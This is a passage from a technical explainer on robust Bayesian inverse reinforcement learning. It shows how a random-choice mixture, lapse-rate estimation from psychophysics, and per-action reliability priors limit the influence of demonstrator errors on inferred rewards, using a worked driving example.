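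A mixture with the correct epsilon does not have this bias, but it gives little information about the exact size of a large gap. Gaps of 8 and 24 lead to predicted crossing rates of 2.53 and 2.50 per cent, a difference that would equal one standard error only after about a quarter of a million trips at the same fork. The analyst can tell that the gap is large, but has to estimate its size from other forks where the options are closer in value.

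Errors also do more damage when they resemble ordinary data. Fujisawa and colleagues measure this resemblance with what they call tail overlap, which is small when the outliers fall where the model predicts few observations. In their analysis of a different robust posterior, a small overlap keeps the bias small even when the share of outliers is substantial. For the driver, a random crossing at a gap of 8 stands out clearly, but one at a gap of 1 looks like an ordinary choice and keeps a weight of 0.91.

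### Why Huber's estimator does not redescend

The mixture takes its form from Huber's contamination model, but its score redescends, while the score of Huber's estimator is only capped. The scores differ because the mixture assumes the bad data are uniform, and Huber made no assumption about their distribution.

*Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (Donoho and Montanari, 2015) describes Huber's reasoning as a game. The statistician picks an estimator, and an opponent then picks the contaminating distribution. The statistician's loss is the variance of the estimate in large samples, and the statistician wants to make the worst possible loss as small as possible. The opponent's best move is the least favourable distribution, the contaminated distribution that carries the least information about the centre. Huber found that its density is the normal density multiplied by 1 − epsilon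 in the middle and falls off exponentially beyond a threshold on either side.

The statistician's best reply is the maximum-likelihood estimator for the least favourable distribution. The logarithm of an exponential tail is a straight line, so the score is constant along each tail. The tails are much lighter than Huber had expected, because an opponent gains little from placing bad data very far away, where a statistician can recognise them and set them aside. With epsilon at 0.05, the threshold is about 1.4 standard deviations from the centre, and the opponent hides the bad data among the roughly 16 per cent of good observations that lie beyond it.

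The uniform mixture assumes that errors are made at random. A random choice is as likely to be disastrous as harmless, so a disastrous choice is good evidence that the random component produced it, and the estimate can safely ignore it. This assumption suits a driver who misses a turn, but not someone trying to mislead the analyst. That person would make errors of moderate size, which the table shows move the estimate most.

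Redescending estimators also have weaknesses. Klooster and Nielsen note that Huber's estimator stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the observations are bad, whereas redescending estimators can usually tolerate a somewhat smaller share. According to Donoho and Montanari, the variance of redescending estimators can also become infinite at some level of contamination. The variance of Huber's estimator cannot become infinite when there is a single centre to estimate, which Huber once considered a notable advantage.

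### How many crossings overturn the conclusion

With epsilon at 0.05, each detour adds 0.123 to the log-odds for A and each crossing subtracts 1.70. One crossing therefore cancels about 14 detours, compared with about 46 under the plain Boltzmann likelihood. The next table varies the number of crossings in the driver's 30 trips.

| Crossings in 30 trips | Odds, Boltzmann | Odds, mixture |
|---|---|---|
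| 0 | 45 to 1 for A | 40 to 1 for A |
| 1 | 9 to 1 for B | 6.5 to 1 for A |
| 2 | 3,600 to 1 for B | 1.05 to 1 for A |
| 3 | 1.5 million to 1 for B | 5.9 to 1 for B |
| 4 | 600 million to 1 for B | 36 to 1 for B |

With no crossings, the mixture weakens the evidence for type A only slightly. Type A is still more probable after one crossing, neither type is clearly favoured after two, and type B is more probable after three. This is reasonable, because under the mixture a type A driver averages 0.8 crossings in 30 trips and a type B driver averages 4.1.

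In a long record, the direction of the evidence depends on the share of trips that are crossings. The evidence balances when crossings make up 2.1 per cent of trips under the Boltzmann likelihood and 6.8 per cent under the mixture, so it takes about three times as many crossings to reach balance under the mixture. The mixture's advantage grows with the driver's dislike of mud. If the gap under A is 24 instead of 8, the balance point falls to 0.6 per cent under the Boltzmann likelihood but barely changes under the mixture, at 6.7 per cent.

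Robust statisticians usually express this kind of tolerance as a breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Marusic and colleagues define one for posteriors. If measurements have normal errors, changing a single measurement can move the posterior arbitrarily far. With Huber's loss and a flat prior, moving it that far requires changing half of the data. With a bounded loss, such as Tukey's, no amount of bad data can move it that far. Marusic and colleagues consider this undesirable and recommend only robust losses that correspond to a genuine likelihood.

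The uniform mixture is a genuine likelihood, since its probabilities add up to 1 over the actions, but its loss is also bounded. Thirty choices between two actions can shift the odds by a factor of at most 39^30, so with a proper prior the posterior never breaks down in this sense. Yet three crossings are enough to reverse the conclusion about the driver. For an analyst choosing between particular reward functions, the share of errors that reverses the decision is more useful than the breakdown point.

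Limiting the influence of each observation does not guarantee a stable estimate of many parameters at once. Donoho and Montanari show that in regression even Huber's estimator can fail when there are few observations per parameter. With two observations per parameter, its worst-case variance becomes infinite once about 19 per cent of the data are bad. In their simulation with 500 observations and 250 parameters, moving the bad observations from 2 to 100 units away raised the standard error only from 1.59 to 1.84 at 5 per cent contamination, but from 1.99 to 37.9 at 18.75 per cent. Their theorem does not cover the mixture or choices among actions, but it does give a reason for caution when an analyst fits a separate reward to every state from a handful of demonstrations.

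### The bound for whole trajectories

If one coin decides for a whole trajectory of T steps, the lowest possible likelihood is epsilon / K^T. The limit on the odds becomes

1 + K^T × (1 − epsilon) / epsilon

This number is enormous for all but the shortest trajectories. With 20 steps, 4 actions and epsilon at 0.05 it is about 21 trillion. The logarithm is easier to work with, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The weight of the trajectory falls below one half only when the negative log-probability of all its steps under the rational component exceeds

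T × ln K + ln[(1 − epsilon) / epsilon] = 20 × 1.386 + 2.944 = 30.7 nats

One bad step therefore counts almost in full until its penalty and the small penalties of the other 19 steps add up to about 31 nats. With beta at 1, this takes a value gap of roughly 30. For example, if the other steps each have a probability of 0.97 and the bad step has a gap of 8, the total penalty is 8.6 nats, and the trajectory's weight differs from 1 by less than one part in a billion. If each step had its own coin, the threshold would be 4.3 nats, and the bad step's weight would be about 0.02.

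Using a separate coin for each step has the opposite weakness. Each step can move the log-odds by at most 4.3 nats, but 20 bad steps can move them by 87. A single coin for the whole trajectory limits its effect to 31 nats, however many steps are bad. Giving each segment of the trajectory its own coin produces intermediate values, shown here with a 5 per cent rate for each coin.

| One coin for every | Penalty at which the weight is one half | Largest shift from all 20 steps |
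|---|---|---|
| Step | 4.3 nats | 87 nats |
| 5 steps | 9.9 nats | 40 nats |
| 20 steps | 30.7 nats | 31 nats |

The trajectory-level weight also multiplies the gradient of every step by the same factor, so once a trajectory crosses the threshold, the estimate loses the information in its good steps along with the bad one.

### Flat regions and several peaks

Huber's loss is convex, so any minimum that a search finds is the best one. Similarly, the Boltzmann log-likelihood has a single peak whenever the action values are linear in the reward parameters, as they are for choices without later consequences. The mixture log-likelihood can have several peaks even then, because a choice's influence fades to zero, which leaves nearly flat regions and lets different groups of choices each produce a separate peak.

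Suppose the only unknown is M, the cost of crossing the mud. On six trips the driver crosses the mud although a detour would have cost only 2, and on four others the driver takes a detour that costs 12. The crossings suggest that M is below 2, and the detours suggest that it is above 12. The plain Boltzmann log-likelihood has one peak, at M = 2.7. The mixture with epsilon at 0.05 allows two explanations. Its log-likelihood is −15.6 at M = 0, where the four detours are treated as random, and −22.2 at M = 20, where the six crossings are. Near M = 7, all ten choices look like mistakes, and the log-likelihood falls to −34.7.

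The first reading is about 700 times as likely as the second. But a sampler that starts at M = 20 and moves in small steps has to cross a region where the likelihood is about 250,000 times lower than at its starting point. It will probably stay near M = 20, and its samples will make it look certain that the driver hates mud. A gradient search that starts at M = 20 stops at once, because the six crossings that should pull M down have weights below one in a million.

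The usual precaution is to start several chains at widely separated reward functions and compare where they settle. Another is annealing, in which the analyst raises the likelihood to a small power and then increases the power to 1 in stages. At a power of 0.1, the valley in the example is only about 3.5 times less likely than the plateau at M = 20, and a chain crosses it easily. Both methods multiply the number of reward functions for which the analyst has to compute action values, and computing them already takes more computation than any other part of Bayesian IRL.

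The starting point of the search also matters. If all rewards start at zero, all actions have equal value and every choice has a weight of exactly 1 − epsilon, so no demonstration is discounted before the search begins. The peak of the plain Boltzmann fit is another sensible starting point. In the example, it lies at 2.7, on the correct side of the valley.

The robust sampler of Bhatia and colleagues needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of parameters, but its guarantee does not cover posteriors with several peaks.

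Marusic and colleagues point out that redescending losses require stronger conditions on the prior, mainly to ensure that a posterior exists. The mixture likelihood of n choices never falls below (epsilon / K)^n, however large the rewards, so if the prior is flat over an unlimited range, the total probability is infinite and there is no posterior to sample from. A Gaussian prior, or a uniform one between fixed limits, solves this. The choice of limits matters because on a plateau the demonstrations hardly distinguish one large reward from another, so the prior almost entirely determines the shape of the posterior there.

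## Setting or learning the random-choice rate

The limit on how far one choice can move the posterior depends on epsilon, the random-choice rate. The analyst can fix this rate beforehand, average over possible rates, or estimate it from the demonstrations.

### Fixing the rate

Christiano and colleagues fixed the random-choice rate at 10 per cent. A fixed rate is easy to implement, and it gives every choice the same odds bound. But a wrong rate biases the estimated rewards, and more data does not remove the bias.

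In the long record with a true gap of 8 and a true epsilon of 0.05, 2.53 per cent of trips are crossings. An analyst who fixes epsilon at 0.04 attributes too many of these crossings to the driver's preferences and estimates a gap of 5.2. At 0.02 the estimate falls to 4.1. At 0.06 the model predicts crossings on at least 3 per cent of trips, however bad the mud is. The record contains fewer than that, so only the prior limits how large the estimated gap becomes.

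### Averaging over a prior

An analyst who is unsure of the rate can give it a prior distribution and integrate it out:

P(D | R) = integral from 0 to 1 of P(D | R, epsilon) × P(epsilon) d epsilon

For the strictly optimal agent of Orseau and colleagues, with their definition of epsilon and a uniform prior, the integral has a closed form. If each state has one optimal action and a record of T choices contains g optimal and b suboptimal ones, it is

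P(D | R) = [1 / (K − 1)]^b × g! × b! / (T + 1)!

For 29 detours and one crossing, this gives 1/930. The same calculation gives the posterior mean of epsilon, (b + 1) / (T + 2), which is 2/32, or about 6 per cent.

With a Boltzmann rational component, the integral over epsilon no longer reduces to two counts, because each choice has its own rational probability. Numerical integration still takes little computation. The action values do not depend on epsilon, so a program can solve the planning problem once for each reward function and then evaluate the likelihood at, say, 50 values of epsilon.

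A uniform prior between 0 and 1 implies that, on average, half of all choices are random. Under hypothesis A, it leads to an average rate of 12 per cent for the driver, although the record contains only one crossing. A beta(1, 19) prior is more realistic for a competent driver because it has an average of 5 per cent and makes small rates more probable than large ones. The record of 29 detours and one crossing favours A by 7.5 to 1 with the uniform prior, by 4.2 to 1 with the beta prior, and by 6.5 to 1 with epsilon fixed at 0.05.

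Averaging also changes the odds bound, because the lowest possible probability of the next choice is now the average of epsilon given the record so far, divided by K. A clean record lowers that average. After 1,000 easy choices without an error, the beta prior gives an average rate of about 0.002, and the bound on the next choice rises from 39 to about 1,000. The higher bound makes sense for a driver who almost never slips, but it removes most of the protection. An analyst who wants a guarantee can exclude rates below some minimum. With a minimum of 0.01, the bound never exceeds 199.

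### Estimating the rate from the demonstrations

Expectation-maximisation estimates epsilon by repeating two steps. The first computes, for each choice, the probability that it was random, which is 1 minus the rational-component weight w. The second replaces epsilon with the average of these probabilities over all N choices:

new epsilon = (1 / N) × [sum over all choices of (1 − w)]

For the driver's record under hypothesis A, with beta at 1 and a starting rate of 0.05, the crossing was random with probability 0.987. Each detour was random with probability 0.0256, because a random choice is a detour half the time. These probabilities sum to 0.987 + 29 × 0.0256 = 1.73, and dividing by 30 gives a new rate of 0.058. Further rounds give 0.062 and 0.064, and the estimate settles near 0.066. This is about two random choices in 30 trips, the crossing that the analyst can see and another that happened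 to be a detour.

Under hypothesis B, the first update lowers the rate from 0.05 to 0.034, and further updates take it to zero. Even without random choices, type B drivers would cross the mud more often than this driver did, so adding random choices does not improve B's fit. The estimate depends on the reward hypothesis, so the analyst must repeat it for each one. With the best rate for each hypothesis, the record favours A by 4.2 to 1. Applying A's rate of 0.066 to both would give 7.9 to 1, which overstates the evidence for A.

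An estimate of zero is a problem because it turns the mixture back into the plain Boltzmann likelihood. Thirty detours without a crossing would produce this estimate under both hypotheses, and the first crossing after that would be treated as evidence with no allowance for a random choice. One way to keep the estimate above zero is to add imaginary choices to the average, for example one random and 19 rational. The first update under A then gives (1 + 1.73) / 50, or 0.055. An analyst who already samples reward functions can also sample epsilon, by drawing a label of "random" or "rational" for every choice and then drawing a new epsilon given the number of each label.

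### When epsilon and beta look alike

None of these methods works well if the choices contain no information about epsilon. Suppose that every choice in a record has a value gap of 2 and that the demonstrator picks the worse option 10 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann model without a random component fits this exactly with beta at ln(9) / 2, or about 1.10. A perfectly rational demonstrator with epsilon at 0.20 fits equally well, since half of the random choices are wrong. Any epsilon between 0 and 0.20 also fits if beta is chosen to match, and more data with the same gap cannot distinguish these combinations. They make different predictions at other gaps.

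| Model | Errors at gap 0.5 | Errors at gap 2 | Errors at gap 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta 1.10, epsilon 0 | 36.6% | 10% | 0.015% |
| Beta 1.42, epsilon 0.10 | 34.7% | 10% | 5.0% |
| Perfect rationality, epsilon 0.20 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Close choices rule out perfect rationality quickly, but they hardly separate the first two models. At a gap of 0.5, the difference of 1.9 percentage points equals two standard errors only after about 2,500 choices. At a gap of 8, about 60 choices are enough, because they would include at least one error with 95 per cent probability under the second model, while even one error would be very surprising under the first. Easy choices with a lot at stake are therefore the most useful for identifying epsilon.

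### Lapses in psychophysics

Psychophysicists have studied this problem for decades. In a typical experiment, an observer says which of two displays contained a faint pattern. As the pattern gets stronger, the share of correct answers rises from 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, towards 100 per cent. Researchers fit an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function, to these shares. Its threshold is the strength at which the observer reaches a given level of performance, and its slope plays much the same role as beta. A lapse is an error, such as one caused by a blink, whose probability does not depend on how easy the trial is.

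Wichmann and Hill (2001) show how assuming a lapse rate of zero can distort a fit. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials, each at a different stimulus strength. In the last and easiest block, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrongly, which lowers the block's score from 100 to 98 per cent. If the model does not allow for lapses, this one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because the model can accommodate an error on an easy trial only with a curve that rises more slowly everywhere. If the lapse rate is free to vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope barely changes, to 1.062, and the fitted lapse rate is 0.014.

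Their lapse rate is the share of wrong answers on arbitrarily easy trials. If a lapse is a guess between two options, this rate is half of epsilon, so their upper limit of 0.06 corresponds to an epsilon of 0.12. *Introspective inference counteracts perceptual distortion* instead defines the lapse rate as the probability of guessing, which equals epsilon.

Wichmann and Hill then simulated 672,000 data sets with known lapse rates between 0 and 5 per cent. They varied the number of trials from 120 to 960 and placed the six pattern strengths in seven different ways. When they fixed the lapse rate at zero, they underestimated the slope by up to 30 per cent, and the bias was worst when the experiment included easy trials. More trials narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing the bias, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95 per cent interval. When they estimated the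 lapse rate instead, the estimates were essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials, though the slope was slightly too high with only 120.

Wichmann and Hill also tried fixing the lapse rate at small positive values. This worked only when the fixed value was within about 0.01 of the true one, or 0.02 on the scale of epsilon. In Wichmann's experiments, the fitted rate ranged from 0 to 0.05 even for a single observer, so no single fixed value would have suited all the data. But Wichmann and Hill warn that the fitted lapse rate is a poor estimate of the true one, since a data set contains few lapses and most of them look like ordinary errors. They fit it only to avoid biasing their estimates of the threshold and slope. An analyst who wants the reward function can fit epsilon for the same reason, but should not report the fitted value as a measure of the driver's carelessness.

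Leaving out the easy trials does not solve the problem. Wichmann and Hill point out that these trials also carry more information about the curve, and that threshold estimates could still be biased when no trial had an expected score above 80 per cent.

### A failed replication

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed that fixing the lapse rate at zero causes bias, but he could not confirm that freeing it removes the bias. In his simulations, estimates of both threshold and slope remained significantly and systematically biased under Wichmann and Hill's procedure. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins adds that the problem was worst when an adaptive method chose the stimulus strength for each trial, and that freeing the lapse rate could then increase the bias.

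The documentation of quickpsy, a software package for fitting these curves, describes a third simulation with the same seven placements and 160 trials at each strength. Its threshold estimates were also biased after the lapse rate was freed. This matches Prins's result, but it is weaker evidence by itself because the simulation used only ten data sets per condition, compared with Wichmann and Hill's 2,000. All three simulations support allowing for lapses, but in two of them freeing the lapse rate was not always enough to prevent bias.

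Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide for users of another fitting program, explains one way the method fails. It describes 3,000 simulated trials from an observer who never lapses. Even at the strongest of the five levels, this observer is right only about 87 per cent of the time, so there are no easy trials. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 0.066 and 0.1 fit the data about equally well, because changes in slope and threshold compensate for changes in lapse rate. The posterior for the lapse rate is only slightly narrower than the prior. The threshold and slope are also uncertain, although the curve fits closely over the tested range.

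In IRL, a model fitted to a driving record that contains only close decisions may predict further close decisions well, but the record doesn't show whether the driver is careless or nearly indifferent between the options. The two explanations lead to different behaviour when the vehicle reaches a road where much more is at stake.

### Collecting easy choices

The guide recommends "free trials", which are so easy that any error is almost certainly a lapse. In IRL, an easy choice is one where every plausible reward function agrees that one option is much worse. A choice between the road to the driver's destination and a road that leads away from it qualifies, but the muddy fork does not, because the gap is only 2 under hypothesis B. When people compare video clips, the analyst can pair a clip of a robot finishing its task with one of it falling over immediately. Where a real error would be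 dangerous, the analyst can present the easy choices in a simulator, provided the driver is about as attentive there as on the road.

One can estimate the random-choice rate from a separate set of easy choices. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of how dim a light mice can see, estimated the lapse rate from lights about 16 times as bright as those it used to estimate the threshold.

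A handful of easy choices is too few to estimate the random-choice rate well. *Psychophysics with children* gave each participant 16 easy trials, and most participants made no errors. Those who did generally made one or two, which correspond to random-choice rates of 12.5 and 25 per cent, so the estimate moves in steps of 12.5 percentage points. Someone who guesses on a third of all trials would still get all 16 right about one time in 18. For a driver with an epsilon of 0.05 and two options, the analyst needs about 120 easy choices for a 95 per cent chance of seeing any error. With 200, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 2.2 percentage points. More options help a little, because fewer random choices are right by luck. With ten options and 200 easy choices, the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

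Errors on easy choices can be lapses, but *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* notes that they can also arise because the observer has poor sensitivity or the range of stimuli is too narrow. It therefore counts as lapses only the errors that remain when performance has levelled off. The analyst can check whether it has levelled off by including easy choices with different gaps, say about 8 and 16. If the driver errs much less often at 16 than at 8, the errors at 8 still depend on the stakes, and treating all of them as random would make epsilon too high.

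Easy choices take time that the demonstrator could use for informative ones. Prins addresses this with an adaptive procedure that tracks uncertainty about the lapse rate but picks each trial to reduce uncertainty about threshold and slope. It includes an easy trial only when a better estimate of the lapse rate would most reduce that uncertainty. A learner that chooses its own questions, like that of Melo and Lopes, could follow the same rule and ask an easy question only when uncertainty about epsilon is limiting the reward estimate.

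Prins also recommends estimating a single lapse rate from all the conditions of an experiment, since a lapse by definition does not depend on the stimulus. *Introspective inference counteracts perceptual distortion* tested this assumption on its own data. It first fitted a separate rate in each of four conditions, but one shared rate scored better on standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. For the driver, this means estimating one epsilon for all forks, so that choices at the easy forks determine the rate used when inferring preferences from the close ones.

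When there are few easy choices, the result depends heavily on the prior, which should suit the people being studied. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* raised the upper limit on the lapse rate from Wichmann and Hill's 0.06 to 0.1 to allow for inattention in elderly people and neurological patients. If lapses are guesses, this raises the upper limit on epsilon from 0.12 to 0.20.

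### A test on human preferences

A random component does not always improve predictions. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied how people choose between two short segments of behaviour in a grid world. The usual model assumes that people compare the total reward within each segment. They proposed instead that people compare regret, meaning how far each segment falls short of optimal behaviour. They scored each model by the average negative log-probability it gave to held-out answers. Lower scores are better, and giving each option a probability of 0.5 would score 0.693.

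On 1,812 human preferences, the total-reward model scored 0.620, the regret model 0.573 and a third model 0.548. When Knox and colleagues added a learned probability that the person answers at random, all three scores stayed the same.

A random component would have improved the scores if the models had given almost no probability to many of the recorded answers. There were evidently few such answers, perhaps because of how Knox and colleagues prepared the data. They kept only 50 of 143 subjects, after removing those who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The excluded subjects were the most likely to answer carelessly, so excluding them may have removed much of the contamination. Preferring to hit the sheep is an error on an easy choice, and they used such errors to exclude people instead of estimating a random-choice rate.

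The scores also suggest that the models were rarely confident. A model that always gave one answer a probability of 74 per cent, and was right 74 per cent of the time, would score 0.573. At that level of confidence, random answers look much like ordinary noise, so the Boltzmann part can account for them. The test therefore shows that a random component was not needed to predict these answers. It does not show whether one would have helped with the 93 subjects the researchers removed, or with comparisons where far more was at stake.

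Even after a result like this, a learner that will receive more demonstrations has reason to keep a small epsilon, because it may yet encounter its first serious error and a small epsilon does little harm in the meantime. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* kept its lapse parameters only when model-selection scores justified them, which is sensible for describing data that are already complete.

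### Checking a range of rates

Whichever method the analyst uses, repeating the inference at several fixed rates helps show whether the conclusion depends on the rate. The table shows the results for the driver's 30 trips, with beta set to 1.

| Epsilon | One crossing | Two crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 to 1 for B | 3,600 to 1 for B |
| 0.01 | 1.7 to 1 for A | 16 to 1 for B |
| 0.02 | 3.1 to 1 for A | 4.5 to 1 for B |
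| 0.05 | 6.5 to 1 for A | 1.05 to 1 for A |
| 0.10 | 10 to 1 for A | 2.9 to 1 for A |
| 0.20 | 13 to 1 for A | 6.0 to 1 for A |

With one crossing, A is more probable at every rate above about 0.6 per cent, so the analyst does not need to know the rate precisely. With two crossings, the answer depends on whether the driver chooses at random on 2 or on 10 per cent of trips, which the analyst cannot determine from the record at this fork. The analyst should then report the conclusion as undecided or collect some easy choices. The same check applies to any decision the vehicle has to make in the meantime. It can take the detour during the roadworks if that is acceptable at every plausible rate.

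A bad value of epsilon is often visible in the fitted model. If the rate is right, the average probability that a choice was random should be close to epsilon, since expectation-maximisation stops changing the rate when the two are equal. Suppose the driver crosses the mud three times in 30 trips and the analyst keeps epsilon at 0.05. Under A the average is 0.12, so either the rate is too low or A is wrong. Estimated rewards that lie at the edge of their prior suggest the opposite error, a rate so high that the model predicts more blunders than occurred.

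If epsilon is estimated from the choices and its posterior looks like its prior, they contain almost no information about it, and the estimates of beta and the rewards may also depend on that prior. If the estimate of epsilon is close to its upper limit, Wichmann and Hill suspect either that the observer was not doing the task properly or that the experiment had no easy trials. Another possibility in IRL is that the driver cares about something missing from every candidate reward function. Raising the limit would then improve the fit by treating more of the driver's deliberate choices as random.

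## Giving each demonstration its own reliability

The uniform-mixture likelihood treats each choice as either rational or random, but a demonstrator can also be partly careless. A tired driver, for example, may still avoid the worst roads but stop noticing small differences between the others. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the problem of sparse noise, therefore give each action a reliability between 0 and 1. Their algorithm estimates these reliabilities along with the rewards, so it also shows which demonstrations look suspicious.

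### Reliability as a hidden variable

Each observed action has its own reliability, written alpha, which replaces beta as the multiplier of the action values in the Boltzmann likelihood. An alpha of 1 gives the ordinary Boltzmann likelihood with beta = 1, and an alpha of 0 means a uniformly random choice.

Nobody observes alpha, so it needs a prior. For sparse noise, the prior should put most reliabilities close to 1 and still allow a few near 0. Zheng and colleagues found no standard distribution between 0 and 1 with this shape, so they changed the variable:

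alpha = exp(−gamma²)

Here gamma can be any real number. A gamma of 0 means full reliability, and a large gamma of either sign means almost none. Their prior on gamma is a Laplace distribution, with density (b / 2) × exp(−b × |gamma|), which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. A higher rate b means more trust in the demonstrations. In terms of alpha, the density is U-shaped, with peaks at full and zero reliability.

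The uniform mixture is a special case of this model. If alpha is 0 with probability epsilon and 1 with probability 1 − epsilon, averaging over alpha gives the uniform-mixture likelihood with beta = 1.

### A discrepancy in the prior

Zheng and colleagues define the Laplace prior through a parameter c and set c² to 1.5 in their experiments. The density they print has a rate of b = c², or 1.5, but they then rewrite it as a mixture of Gaussians with a different rate. The variances of these Gaussians follow an exponential distribution with mean 2 / c², which is also the variance of the mixture. A Laplace distribution with rate b has variance 2 / b², so the mixture has a rate of b = c, or about 1.22. The algorithm's update formula matches the mixture, so the results were probably produced with a rate of 1.22.

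The difference matters to anyone who copies the setting. Under the prior, about 10 per cent of actions have a reliability below 0.1 at a rate of 1.5, compared with 16 per cent at 1.22. Neither prior describes very sparse noise, since at 1.22, 36 per cent of actions have a reliability below one half.

A second constant, set to 0.5, weakens the prior further by multiplying its logarithm, which halves the rate of a Laplace prior. The algorithm instead squares the likelihood and leaves the prior unchanged, which Zheng and colleagues treat as equivalent. The posterior for gamma peaks in the same place either way, but squaring the likelihood makes it narrower, as if the demonstrator had taken each action twice. The calculations below use a rate of 1.22 and omit this constant.

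### The algorithm

The method is a form of expectation-maximisation. It starts from a guess at the reward function, estimates how reliable each action is under that guess, re-estimates the rewards using those reliabilities, and repeats both steps until the rewards stop changing.

The first step, the E-step, needs the posterior distribution of gamma for each action, which has no closed form. The Laplace prior also has a kink at zero, and for positive gamma its product with the likelihood can have both a peak and a dip, which makes the posterior awkward to sample. The mixture of Gaussians removes this difficulty by adding a second hidden variable for each action, the precision lambda (the inverse variance) of the Gaussian from which gamma was drawn. For a fixed lambda, the prior on gamma is smooth.

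A variational approximation then treats gamma and lambda as independent in the posterior and alternates between two updates:

1. Set the expected precision to b / √E[gamma²], where E[gamma²] is the current average of gamma squared.
2. Set the distribution of gamma to the likelihood of the action times a Gaussian with mean zero and that precision, and recompute E[gamma²].

When an action looks bad under the current rewards, the likelihood favours a large gamma, so E[gamma²] rises. This lowers the expected precision, and the wider Gaussian allows gamma to grow further. When an action looks good, the same loop keeps gamma near zero. A Gaussian prior would fix the precision, so the model could not lower it for the few actions that look bad.

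The average in the second update requires importance sampling. The distribution of gamma is symmetric and has a single peak on the positive side, so the algorithm fits a Gaussian to that peak, samples from the Gaussian, and weights each sample by the ratio of the true density to the Gaussian density. In the experiments, fewer than 80 samples per action were enough on average, and the two updates usually converged in fewer than ten rounds. The last set of samples is also used to compute the averages of alpha and alpha squared.

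The second step, the M-step, re-estimates the rewards. The expected log-likelihood of an action is E[alpha] × Q(s, a) minus the expectation of a log-sum-exp term, which has no closed form either. Zheng and colleagues replace that term with a quadratic upper bound that requires only the averages of alpha and alpha squared. They then sample reward functions with PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's Markov chain Monte Carlo method, and use the mean of the samples as the new reward function.

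The algorithm returns one reward function and a reliability for each action. Its samples represent uncertainty about the rewards, but it keeps only their mean, which can be a poor summary. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2014) gives an example with five states in a row, in which the demonstrator acts optimally everywhere and the prior is centred on the true rewards. The best policy for the posterior mean still takes the wrong action in the first state, while the most probable reward function leads to the right policy. Using the mean also removes expectation-maximisation's usual guarantee that each round fits at least as well as the last, because the guarantee requires an M-step that improves its objective, and a sample mean might not improve it.

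For discrete actions, an analyst can avoid most of this machinery. Each action has only one unknown reliability so, as with the integral over epsilon, a program can average the likelihood over about 50 values of gamma without solving the planning problem again. An ordinary sampler can then use the averaged likelihood and keep the full posterior over rewards.

### How fast a bad action's probability falls

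Averaging over gamma gives the marginal likelihood of an action, which determines how far a bad choice can move the posterior. With two actions and a value gap G, the worse action has probability

P(worse | alpha) = 1 / (1 + exp(alpha × G))

This is close to one half when alpha × G is well below 1, and close to zero when alpha × G is well above 1. Since alpha = exp(−gamma²), the product is below 1 when gamma² exceeds ln G. For a large gap, the marginal likelihood is therefore roughly one half times the prior probability that |gamma| exceeds √(ln G). With K actions, the factor of one half becomes about 1/K.

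Under the Laplace prior, the probability that |gamma| exceeds x is exp(−b × x), which gives

P(worse) ≈ ½ × exp(−b × √(ln G))

A Gaussian prior with standard deviation s has much lighter tails. The probability that |gamma| exceeds x falls roughly like exp(−x² / (2s²)), and substituting √(ln G) for x turns this into a power of the gap:

P(worse) is roughly proportional to G^(−1 / (2s²))

up to a factor that changes very slowly. Zheng and colleagues compare the two priors at equal density at gamma = 0. With b = 1.22, this makes s about 0.65 and the exponent about −1.18. The table gives the probability of the worse action from numerical integration.

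| Value gap | Boltzmann, beta = 1 | Gaussian prior | Laplace prior | Uniform mixture, epsilon = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 19.9% | 25.0% | 13.8% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 24 | about 4 in 100 billion | 0.55% | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.0045% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | about 1 in 100 million | 0.53% | 2.5% |

Increasing the gap from 24 to 1,000 lowers the log-likelihood by 976 under the Boltzmann model, by 4.8 with the Gaussian prior and by 1.1 with the Laplace prior. But neither prior sets a fixed floor on an action's probability, as the uniform mixture does, because both give zero probability to a reliability of exactly 0. For any positive alpha, however small, a large enough gap makes alpha × G large. Reserving a small probability epsilon for a reliability of exactly 0 guarantees that no action's probability falls below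 epsilon / K, while still allowing for degrees of reliability.

The distinction between heavy tails and a true bound also matters elsewhere in robust statistics. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) studies models that assign each new observation to one of several hidden states. It finds that a single distant observation can still push the model into a different state when Student's t, a common heavy-tailed distribution, replaces the normal distribution. The difference in log-likelihood between two Student's t distributions can grow without limit, although only slowly. In IRL the missing bound matters less if the prior limits the size of the rewards, which also limits the gap between two actions. With the Laplace prior at this rate, the probability of the worse action stays above the mixture's 2.5 per cent until the gap reaches about 400.

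The same ordering holds in high-stakes states. In the earlier example with a penalty theta per metre of mud, the Boltzmann pull on theta grew in proportion to the length of the crossing. At theta = 1, the pulls of the 8-metre and 80-metre crossings are both between 1 and 2 under the Gaussian prior, so the pull stops growing with length but does not disappear. Under the Laplace prior they are about 0.5 and 0.3, still larger than under the mixture.

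### The driver's record

Under the Laplace prior, the 29 detours and one crossing favour hypothesis A by about 88 to 1, compared with 6.5 to 1 under the mixture. The prior assumes so much unreliability that a type B driver should cross the mud on one trip in four, so 29 detours in 30 trips count heavily against B. The larger ratio is therefore not a sign that the method recognises the slip better. Even a type A driver should cross on almost one trip in ten, which is a strange prediction for someone who hates mud. A higher rate would lower both predictions.

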